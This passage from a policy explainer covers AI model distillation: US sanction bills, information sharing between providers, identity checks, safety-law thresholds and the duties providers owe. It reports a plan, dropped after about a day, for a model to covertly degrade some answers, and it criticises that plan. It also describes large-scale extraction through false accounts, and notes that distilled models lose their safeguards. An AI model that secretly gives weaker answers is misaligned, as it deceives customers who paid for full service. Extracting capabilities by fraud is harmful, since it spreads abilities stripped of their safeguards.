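- It breaks terms of service that specifically prohibit using the model's outputs to train or improve another model.

Under the bill, the government could infer the purpose of requests from circumstances such as their volume and timing, their focus on particular abilities, the coordinated use of many accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic used much the same signals to link accounts to Chinese companies. The bill sets no minimum number of exchanges and no standard of proof.

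The bill protects only closed models with American owners, and it would punish only foreign people and companies. It would not cover an American start-up that used false accounts to distill Claude, or a Chinese company that distilled an open-weight Llama model. The obvious targets are companies based in China or Russia, or controlled from there, but the definition of an "entity of concern" also includes any other foreign person who carries out or attempts an extraction. A researcher in Toronto who used a genuine account to train an open chat model, in breach of a provider's terms, could therefore qualify. The government would probably ignore such a person, but the definition does not require it to.

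The bill also covers foreign resellers, but not American ones. It defines a "fraudulent account network provider" as a foreign entity that knowingly supplies accounts to buyers excluded by the AI provider's regional limits. It exempts services that only disguise a user's location to support free expression, which protects ordinary VPNs.

SenseTime's alleged purchase of transcripts is harder to address under the House bill. The bill describes the prohibited conduct as "querying", and a company that buys Claude's answers from a data vendor hasn't queried Claude. The government might still be able to act against a foreign vendor, but could have trouble acting against the company that trained a model on the answers.

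### From assessment to sanctions

On August 5, U.S. Senators Bill Hagerty and Andy Kim and two colleagues introduced a similar bill, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, or BLADE Act (S. 5252). It defines extraction in almost the same way, but refers to "extraction" instead of "querying", so it might cover transcript purchases slightly better. The two bills differ most in their penalties.

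| | House bill, as introduced | BLADE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of who is extracting | Within 180 days | Within 180 days |
| Public list of those responsible | Yes, with entries for up to five years | Yes, with no stated limit |
| Export blacklist | A government committee votes on each company | Commerce must add each company |
| Freezing of property | The president may order it | The president must order it |
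| Waiver | None needed | The president may certify that it serves the national interest |

The export blacklist is the Commerce Department's Entity List. American companies generally need a license to send listed companies the goods, software or technology that the listing covers. Freezing property under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act is more severe, because it blocks all dealings in any of the company's property that is in, or comes into, the United States or an American's possession. Both bills make exceptions for food, medicine and humanitarian aid.

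The House bill originally gave the assessment and the public list to the State Department, but the committee moved them to Commerce. In the text as introduced, the vote on the Entity List covers only extraction after the assessment is finished, and the vote must take place within 210 days of the bill becoming law. If officials took the full 180 days for the assessment, the first vote would cover about a month of activity and leave out every campaign reported so far. Commerce could still list the companies behind those campaigns under its existing powers, and the bill's optional sanctions would also apply to them. The U.S. Senate's *BLADE Act* (2026) avoids the problem by covering past extraction as well.

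*From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues that penalties should be optional. It sees the aim as changing the companies' behavior, and a president who can postpone sanctions has something to offer a company that stops. The BLADE Act's waiver preserves some of this flexibility, but the president would have to justify each exemption to Congress in writing. The argument for automatic penalties is that a president who is free to choose may never impose them. Just Security itself acknowledges the long history of weak American responses to intellectual property theft in China. The announcement by the Office of Sen. Bill Hagerty, *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026), describes the bill as authorizing penalties, although the bill's text requires them.

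The choice matters most for Alibaba. Anthropic attributes more exchanges to Alibaba than to any other company, so an honest assessment would probably have to consider it. But Alibaba is also one of the world's largest online retailers, and freezing its property would affect many businesses unrelated to AI. Just Security warns that sanctions could disrupt payments, hosting and licensing, and would raise hard questions for American companies with products built on Chinese open-weight models. It recommends transition periods and special licenses to limit the damage.

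FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the House bill, overstates what distillation can do when it argues that the bill would close a loophole in the chip controls because China distills American models "instead of training its own". The accused companies do train their own models, and they would still need a lot of computing power even on a generous estimate of distillation's value. A listing could make the chips they need harder to get, so it might slow a company even if it did nothing to stop the distillation.

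### Letting companies define the offense

The third condition in the definition has attracted the most serious criticism. Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the House bill but argues that federal sanctions should not depend on a company's terms of service. These private contracts differ between providers, change often and prohibit some conduct that poses little security risk.

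A foreign company that trained an email classifier on Google's answers would have met the bill's third condition under the broad ban in Google's 2023 terms, but not after Google narrowed the ban to competing models. Google would therefore have changed what was punishable without any action by Congress. The bill would also impose sanctions for breaking terms that an American court might refuse to enforce, since copyright law may override them.

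Maldonado would instead define the offense as intentional account fraud combined with systematic efforts to extract a model's capabilities. This would cover nearly all the campaigns Anthropic has described, most of which relied on false accounts or resellers. It would leave out the researcher in Toronto and a foreign company that openly bought millions of answers under its own name, though the provider could close that company's account.

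Deleting the third condition alone wouldn't remove the companies' influence. The first condition covers anyone who gets around "contractual" access controls, and providers decide whom to exclude. Anthropic, for example, bars Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The exemption for legitimate training also depends on the provider, because it covers only training that the provider or its terms permit. Maldonado wants explicit protection for academic research, open-source development and security testing. Such protection would do little harm, since none of the reported campaigns closely resembles a university project.

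The arguments for relying on terms of service better support treating a breach as evidence than treating it as sufficient on its own. Distillation methods change quickly, and providers can update their terms faster than Congress can amend a law. A provider's refusal also shows which sales it did not agree to.

Maldonado's second objection is that the public list would probably rely heavily on what AI companies report about their rivals. Both bills forbid the government to publish a provider's confidential information without its permission, so a company could be listed without being able to see the account records used as evidence against it. Just Security is more optimistic about the assessments. It expects them to produce findings on each company's methods and how much it depends on distillation, which would improve a debate based mostly on providers' accusations. The two positions are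 compatible if the government publishes a summary of the evidence for each listing, as Maldonado proposes, and has someone other than the provider check the records.

IAPS also proposes that the House bill bar federal agencies from using models made by companies that the assessment identifies, with exceptions for research and national security. It would have Congress deem those companies to have taken part in significant trade-secret theft, which would allow sanctions under a 2022 law. Courts have not yet decided whether collecting answers through an API is trade-secret theft, and this provision would settle the question by statute. A company could then face penalties for theft based on a breach of contract.

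### Where the bills stand

Congress often passes smaller bills by adding them to its annual defense bill, and Just Security named H.R. 8283 as a candidate for this. The House passed its version of the defense bill on July 22. None of the first 260 or so amendments listed in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* concerns distillation. The closest amendment would have a Pentagon office track China's AI capabilities and prepare to counter hostile AI.

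On December 8, leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated between the two chambers. The committee's announcement does not list individual provisions. The text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, has nine divisions. The last, "Other Matters," could include a bill like H.R. 8283. Even if it does, both chambers would still have to pass the text and the president would have to sign it.

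In mid-November, supporters including Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, were still urging Congress to pass H.R. 8283 as a separate bill. The Senate referred the BLADE Act to its banking committee the day it was introduced. Tim Scott, one of the act's sponsors, chairs that committee, which should help the bill get a hearing.

A less contentious bill from October would have the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop guidance on distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Maldonado also wants NIST to write standards for detecting extraction and tracing who is behind it. Good standards would be useful whether or not sanctions work, especially to smaller providers that can't afford their own investigators.

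### Sharing information between competitors

A reseller that loses its Claude accounts can open new ones with OpenAI or Google. If Anthropic could quickly pass on the payment details and network addresses it had found, the other two might block the reseller before it collected many outputs. But the three companies compete, and antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Some sharing already takes place through the Frontier Model Forum. According to Just Security, Bloomberg reported in April that this sharing remained limited because the companies weren't sure what the law allows.

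Narrow sharing of this kind would probably be legal. Courts usually weigh the benefits of such cooperation against any harm to competition, and a warning about stolen payment cards does little to raise prices. But lawyers have to judge each case separately, which is too slow when a distiller can collect thousands of answers in an hour. An article in Just Security suggests starting with a joint statement from the antitrust agencies, like their 2014 statement on cybersecurity, and then passing a law. The article's author works at the Law Reform Institute, which had asked the agencies for such a statement.

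The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would create two exemptions, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*. The first would let companies share information in good faith if their only purpose was to prevent, investigate or reduce an AI security risk. The second, which has little to do with distillation, would let companies agree to delay or limit the release of dangerous models if they gave written notice first. The attorney general could ask a court to stop anyone who abused the exemptions. The sponsors' list of endorsers includes Google and the Law Reform Institute but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

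The main danger is that one provider's mistakes would spread to the others. In the earlier example of a test that wrongly flagged about 1,000 honest accounts, each customer could still go to another provider. If all the leading providers acted on the same list, a wrongly accused customer could lose access to all of them. A provider might also be too quick to flag a start-up that competes with it. The sponsors' announcement describes no way for customers to contest an accusation. The risk would be smaller if companies shared the evidence, such as a stolen card number, and each decided for itself what to do about the account.

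### Identity checks for customers

Congress could also require providers to identify their customers, as banks must. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a similar rule for cloud companies that rent out computing power. It would have required them to verify foreign customers' identities and report some large AI training runs. A rule aimed at distillation would also need to cover API accounts and the cloud platforms and aggregators that resell models.

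Checking every customer would be expensive and intrusive, so a rule might apply only to heavy users, such as accounts that send more than 10,000 exchanges a month. That rule would have covered every account at Alibaba's alleged peak, when about 3,500 accounts each sent roughly 850 exchanges a day, or 25,000 a month. But Alibaba could have stayed within the limit by spreading its 3 million daily exchanges over about 9,000 accounts. Anthropic says Alibaba used 25,000 accounts that spring, so it could have done this without much difficulty.

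A limit per account works only if the provider can recognize accounts that belong together. Identity checks would help if they made false accounts more expensive to create, but they would not stop the use of stolen API keys. They would also burden honest customers, including people with good reasons to hide their identity from their own government. Just Security reports that industry groups have already complained about the burden that H.R. 8283 alone would place on cloud providers, which would have to screen customers for links to listed companies.

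### China's response

On April 24, the day after NSTM-4, the State Department reportedly raised the issue with Beijing in a formal message and told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Talks in Chengdu in July did not end the dispute. On September 9, the day after the joint advisory, China rejected the accusations and threatened countermeasures.

The threat strengthens the argument for optional sanctions, because a president who can withhold a penalty can also negotiate over China's response. It could equally discourage a president from ever imposing one, which the BLADE Act's sponsors presumably want to prevent.

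China's commerce ministry has also complained that American companies distill Chinese models. Many Chinese developers permit distillation of their open-weight models, so these cases often differ from the distillation of American models. But an American company that broke a Chinese provider's terms would face no penalty under H.R. 8283 or the BLADE Act, because both bills protect only American-owned models and punish only foreigners. This makes it harder to present the bills as a defense of a general principle. Other governments could more easily support a rule against account fraud that applied regardless of the provider's or customer's nationality.

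### Whether safety laws reach distilled models

Sanctions depend on how a company obtained its training data, while safety laws impose duties on the developer of a powerful model however it was made. These laws could matter more if a distilled model has the dangerous abilities of the model it was trained on but not its safeguards. However, most of them identify powerful models by the amount of computation used in training. Distillation reduces the amount a developer needs, so a distilled model may fall below the threshold.

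The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines count the computation used to generate synthetic data towards this threshold, along with pre-training and fine-tuning. Distilled models may still fall below the threshold, because generating answers takes far less computation than training the model that writes them.

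Suppose a developer pre-trains a student with 100 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and generating text takes about two. The developer then buys 7.6 million answers of 5,000 tokens each, or 38 billion tokens, from a teacher with a trillion parameters, and keeps a quarter of them for fine-tuning:

pre-training: 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.2 × 10¹³ = 7.2 × 10²⁴

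writing the answers: 2 × 10¹² × 3.8 × 10¹⁰ = 7.6 × 10²²

fine-tuning: 6 × 10¹¹ × 9.5 × 10⁹ = 5.7 × 10²¹

The total is about 7.3 × 10²⁴, more than a quarter below the threshold, and the purchased answers account for only 1% of it. But Epoch AI roughly guessed that distillation can reduce the computing power a company needs severalfold. If the saving were threefold, the student would perform like a model trained with about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twice the threshold. The calculation leaves out the teacher's own training because the act counts the computation used to train the model in question. The developer would have to estimate the second line, since providers of closed models rarely disclose how large those models are.

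The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, including its capabilities. A distilled model could therefore still come under the stricter rules, but only after someone had noticed its capabilities.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered any model made by "knowledge distillation" from one of those models, if the computation for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. It defined distillation as using a larger model to train a smaller one, so this clause would not have covered a model as large as Claude that was trained on Claude's answers.

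Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to California's law, so the distillation clause may have been removed. California's law sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, counting a model's original training and any later modifications, and has no separate test for distillation. The student model in the example would reach only 7% of that threshold.

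Counting part of the teacher's training toward the student's total would cover more student models, but regulators would need to know which teacher the developer had used, and a company that distilled without permission has a strong reason to hide that. Testing what a model can do avoids this difficulty. The British and American institutes that examined Kimi K3's hacking abilities didn't need to know whose outputs Moonshot had trained the model on.

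## The arguments over what developers owe, and to whom

US law does not require providers to prevent others from training on their models' outputs, or to allow it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore set their own policies, and people disagree about whether they have a duty to prevent such training or only a financial interest in doing so.

### Reasons for control

Anthropic argues on safety grounds that providers should stop unauthorized distillation. It says leading models could help someone develop a bioweapon or attack a computer network if safeguards didn't prevent it. A student model can learn the underlying abilities without the safeguards, and once its developer publishes the parameters, nobody can take them back. The Frontier Model Forum adds that distillers don't have to ask about weapons to transfer dangerous abilities, because scientific reasoning learned from harmless questions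 may carry over to fields such as chemistry and biology.

In training experiments, student models often refuse less after distillation, which partly supports the premise about safeguards, though ordinary fine-tuning can have the same effect. Sokhansanj (2026) replies in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that nobody knows how much distillation contributes to dangerous abilities. Sokhansanj suggests that CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, study this and check whether existing open-weight models already offer the same help. If they do, stopping a distiller prevents little harm.

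Nathan Lambert objects on Interconnects that insecure APIs spread dangerous abilities much faster than distillation does. Members of a Discord group got unauthorized access to Claude Mythos during a small private test, without having to train anything. But a provider can cut off intruders once it finds them, while nobody can withdraw a published model. The safety argument therefore still holds for dangerous abilities that no open model has yet. It doesn't justify stopping all distillation, because a model can also learn harmless skills from Claude, such as repairing spreadsheets.

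The investment argument is that developers will invest less in future models if they can't recover their costs. IAPS cites Epoch AI data suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic have spent more than $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024. A distiller can build on that work while paying only for the models' answers, then sell a similar model for less. IAPS therefore wants the government to help stop distillation.

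However, lost sales reduce investment only if they make a project unprofitable. Suppose a developer could spend $10 billion on a model that would earn $14 billion after running costs. If distillation took a fifth of those earnings, the developer would still receive $11.2 billion and should build the model. It should abandon the project only if distillation took more than $4 billion, or about 29% of the earnings.

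*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) finds a similar gap between private and public interests in a mathematical model of how openly developers release their technology. In one illustrative case, the strength of public reuse ranges from 0 to 1. A developer may profit from becoming less open once reuse exceeds 2/9, but forcing it to stay open can reduce overall welfare only once reuse exceeds 2/3. Between those values, a company may want a restriction that doesn't benefit the public. Nobody knows where distillation falls on this scale, and *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* notes that empirical research has largely neglected the trade-off.

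According to Bruegel's *How DeepSeek has changed artificial intelligence and what it means for Europe* (2025), letting models learn from one another speeds up innovation and lowers prices, but it can also discourage original work. Bruegel argues that developers still need some protection, but less than earlier innovators did, because AI makes innovation cheaper.

Another argument is that a seller who can foresee serious harm, and could reasonably prevent it, shares responsibility for it. Providers can foresee that some distillers will release powerful models with weak safeguards, so they share responsibility if they keep selling to those distillers. Anthropic used similar reasoning to justify Claude Fable 5's covert limits on AI development.

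The best reply is that providers often can't foresee much. In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, mkotlikov points out that the code for preparing training data looks the same whether a customer is building a leading model or a small one for its own product. A provider that has traced thousands of accounts to a company with a record of weak safeguards knows far more than one that receives a single request for a proof, so it bears more responsibility. This supports acting against identified campaigns but gives little reason to treat every customer as a suspect.

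### Reasons against control

Developers with little computing power and few users can't easily produce the best training data themselves. If the companies that can produce it are free to refuse potential competitors, they may keep their lead even when someone else could offer a better product. Sokhansanj concludes that broad new rights over outputs would concentrate AI in a few companies. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) supports sanctions for fraud but argues that making American models impossible to distill would protect two or three companies to everyone else's detriment.

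The danger grows as providers enter new markets, because their terms forbid customers from competing with them. According to mkotlikov, Anthropic's Claude Cowork, a general assistant for office work, now competes with Harvey and Legora, two legal software companies that build on Claude.

A provider can reply that newcomers can train on other models' outputs. Sequoia Capital reports that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 to write training examples for its Inkling model. But if Kimi models got some of their ability from training on Claude's outputs, as Anthropic's accusations imply, this alternative depends partly on the distillation that Anthropic wants to stop.

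Restrictions could also hinder researchers and small developers, as Lambert argues in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. These groups use outputs in many indirect ways. A team might have GPT write examples for training a small model that converts PDFs into clean text, use that model to convert a large collection, and train a new model from scratch on the result. Lambert asks whether the new model is distilled from GPT. An unclear rule most harms people who can't afford a lawyer to answer that question, so Lambert wants policy to target API abuse rather than distillation itself. NVIDIA's industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* similarly opposes sweeping restrictions on techniques.

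Lambert acknowledges that providers have mostly left these users alone. But automated detection could end this informal tolerance, because a classifier applies to graduate students as well as to Alibaba unless the provider builds in an exception.

Critics also accuse leading AI companies of hypocrisy for objecting to distillation, or training on their models' outputs, when they trained on other people's work without permission and defended this as fair use. Willems (2025), in *The Fair Use Paradox*, notes that both practices use patterns in existing text to produce a new model with its own parameters, and argues that a better defense of the companies' own training weakens their complaint about distillation. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, finds the same inconsistency in the US government. In a brief filed on September 1 to support OpenAI against the New York Times,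 the Justice Department called OpenAI's training "exceedingly transformative". About a week later, three agencies condemned Chinese companies for distilling American models. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) adds that Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna also learned from GPT models, and argues that calling only the Chinese companies thieves is a double standard.

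Fedasiuk gives the best reply to the charge of hypocrisy, which is that authors could sue Anthropic in an American court and won the largest copyright settlement in history, but Anthropic has no court in which it could make Moonshot pay. Fudan University also describes a June 2025 ruling in the authors' case that treated training on lawfully acquired books differently from acquiring pirated ones. Under a similar distinction for distillation, using false accounts and stolen API keys would be wrong, but training on outputs that a customer had openly bought would not. The charge of hypocrisy therefore weakens complaints about training more than complaints about fraud. It does not affect the safety argument, because how Anthropic acquired its books does not change how dangerous a distilled model is.

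The last objection is that one company's refusal achieves little. If distillers can buy similar outputs elsewhere, a provider that turns them away loses revenue without stopping the student model from being trained, and nobody has a duty to make a pointless sacrifice. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) doubts that even the United States can stop the trade. Moonshot's reported switch to Google's and Meta's models suggests that distillers can find substitutes.

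But a substitute may be worse or more expensive, so a refusal can still cause a delay. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, uses an economic model to argue that controls on dangerous AI delay its spread but don't contain it permanently. Governments and companies should use that time to prepare defenses and to control whatever else an attacker needs to cause harm with AI, which for a biological attack might include laboratory supplies.

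Providers could also refuse together to serve distillers. Suppose three providers each earn $10 million a year from distillers, and the resulting models cause $60 million of harm to the public unless all three refuse. A provider that refuses alone gives up $10 million and prevents no harm, while all three together would give up $30 million and prevent the full $60 million. In this example, a provider has little reason to refuse alone but a good reason to support a common rule.

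### Duties to the public, customers and investors

These arguments involve duties to different people, and a provider that appeals to one duty may be acting on another. One way to check is to ask whether enough money would change the provider's decision. A higher price can make up for lost sales, but it doesn't make it safe to sell outputs that would help a buyer create a dangerous model without safeguards.

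A duty to protect the public from dangerous models covers every distiller, including an American company that pays full price under its own name, as well as the provider's own small models. It doesn't cover harmless student models, even if they compete with the provider. Because the public also benefits from research and competition, the provider should choose the narrowest restriction that works. To meet this duty, a provider might also give away examples of safe behavior for others to train on, since China Unicom's researchers used about 50,000 such examples to make DeepSeek's student models safer.

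A developer's duty to its investors is to protect the company's income. In June 2026, Anthropic submitted draft papers for a public sale of its shares. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Investors have reason to object to any competitor that distills Claude, whether in Beijing or San Francisco, unless it pays enough to make up for the lost sales. Lambert makes a related point on Interconnects, where he expresses little sympathy for providers that seek government action against Chinese companies that simply pay for answers and use the API as intended.

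Neither duty explains a rule that, like CNAS's definition, covers only distillation for foreign adversaries. Such a rule depends on a national security interest in keeping AI from particular governments and their armed forces. A provider can reasonably help its government defend that interest, but it shouldn't present the rule as a general safety measure.

Developers owe customers the product they paid for, which limits how they may fight distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic said it was developing countermeasures that would not make its service worse for legitimate customers. Its plan to covertly weaken some of Fable 5's answers, which it dropped after about a day, would have put some of those customers at risk of getting worse answers. mkotlikov objected that these customers would still have paid full price, and compared the policy to a fuel station that charges for premium and secretly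 pumps regular.

Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect 0.03% of traffic, or 300 of every million requests. Those requests would have received weaker answers, but the estimate doesn't show how many would have come from people the policy wasn't meant to affect, so it doesn't establish whether the limit was fair. A visible refusal at least lets a customer complain or go elsewhere.

A general warning, such as Anthropic's disclosure of the policy in the system card, helps customers choose a provider, but they still can't tell which answers to distrust. A notice on each altered answer would solve that problem, and it need not reveal what triggered the change. But distillers could then discard the marked answers, so openly refusing the request would usually be simpler. Someone using a stolen payment card has no claim to good answers, but the provider will sometimes mistake an honest customer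 for a thief. The duty to customers is therefore a strong reason to refuse openly instead of secretly altering answers, even if secret changes would do more damage to a distiller's model.

### Comparing the options

| Policy | Effect on safety | Effect on researchers and small developers | Effect on the provider's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free use | No check before training | Widest access | More sales of outputs, but more competition |
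| Conditional licences | Can require tests and safeguards | Good access if they can afford it | Fees can offset lost sales |
| Limits only on dangerous abilities | Targets the main risk, but may miss reasoning that carries over | Wide access outside sensitive fields | Little protection from competitors |
| Limits by customer identity | Weak if an approved customer publishes its model | Depends on nationality or employer | Keeps out selected competitors |
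| Research exemptions | Depends on how the provider reviews projects | Helps universities, not start-ups | Probably a small loss |
| Selling its own small models | The provider can test them first | Useful, but with less choice of method | New sales and continued control |

Free use has some support in the industry. Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026) quotes Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, as saying he would "do nothing" about Chinese distillation and that there could be an "American distillation regime". Free use would do the most for competition, but the public would have to rely on other laws and on the student model's developer for safety.

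Conditional licences could satisfy more of the arguments. Sequoia Capital proposes that leading developers sell training rights to verified companies in the United States and allied countries. The provider would meter and audit their use, and could temporarily withhold its newest abilities and exclude the most sensitive parts of biology and cybersecurity. Sequoia invests in AI start-ups that might benefit, but the proposal directly addresses the investment argument by putting a price on training. A licence would meet the safety duty only if it also required testing before the buyer releases its model. Bruegel suggests charging more for longer extractions of data, which would avoid negotiating every licence but could penalize honest heavy users.

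Limiting only the most dangerous abilities fits the safety duty better than limiting customers by nationality, because an approved company in Paris can publish a model that anyone in the world can download. Identity checks still help enforce a licence, since a provider can't audit a customer without knowing who it is. A research exemption also needs them, because fraudsters have exploited providers' educational and research programs.

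Providers could also meet some of the demand with small models of their own. *Position* (2025) would require leading developers to release small "analog" models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* would instead offer companies antitrust protection for sharing information about distillation if they regularly published capable open-weight models, after independent evaluators had checked the risks. That would give small developers something in return for cooperation among the largest companies. But users could still remove the published models' safeguards, so the evaluators would have to test for that too.

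### A university's request

Suppose a university wants 100,000 reasoning traces from a leading closed model to train an open-weight medical model. The traces would cost about $20,000 at the earlier estimate of 20 cents for an answer with its reasoning.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell their models' full reasoning, so the university would need a special agreement or have to settle for the explanations in the visible answers. It would also need to know whether the provider considers a free medical model a competitor, since the standard terms leave this unclear.

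A detection system could flag the project as a distillation campaign. The university would send many similar requests for step-by-step reasoning about one subject, and its total would be two thirds of the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek. Sokhansanj suggests that even DeepSeek's number may have been close to ordinary industry practice. Volume alone is therefore weak evidence of whether the provider should object, and the university should describe its project to the provider before sending any requests.

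Answers to most medical questions, such as which drugs interact, would give an attacker little help. The university could leave out questions about altering viruses or making toxins. Reasoning learned from the other questions may still carry over to those subjects, so the university should also test the base model and the trained student on dangerous biology before publishing anything. The test should include versions of both models trained not to refuse, since anyone who downloads the model could do the same. If the student is no more capable than the base model, the traces have added no measurable danger. If it is much more capable, the university could keep the parameters private and offer hospitals access through an API with safeguards.

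The investment argument is weaker here but still applies. A free medical model could take some health-care customers from the provider, especially if other companies built products on it. A ban on commercial use, like Alpaca's, would reduce that loss but would also prevent many clinics from using the model. On the other side, the fairness argument is unusually strong because university researchers wrote much of the medical literature that leading models presumably learned from.

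The university could also use R1, which DeepSeek's license allows anyone to distill. With the closed model provider's permission, it could buy 1,000 answers from that model for about $200, generate another 1,000 with R1, train a student model on each set and compare the results. If the two students performed equally well, the university wouldn't need the closed model, and a refusal would do little for safety. The provider's decision would matter more, for patients and for safety, if the student trained on the closed model's answers were much better.

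A policy of free use would let the project proceed without a safety test. Under a limit by nationality, the provider might accept an American university and reject a Chinese one, even though people in both countries could download the finished model. A small medical model sold by the provider might serve hospitals well, but the university's researchers couldn't choose the base model or publish their training data.

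A research exemption with the conditions of a licence fits this case best. The agreement would name the researchers, set the topics and require the safety test before release. It should also guarantee that the provider won't secretly alter the answers, because a student model trained on weakened medical reasoning could give patients bad advice. If the provider refuses, it should state whether its reason is safety or competition. The university could then address a safety concern by agreeing to more tests or a narrower set of questions, or a commercial concern by paying a higher fee or accepting limits on how others may use the model.
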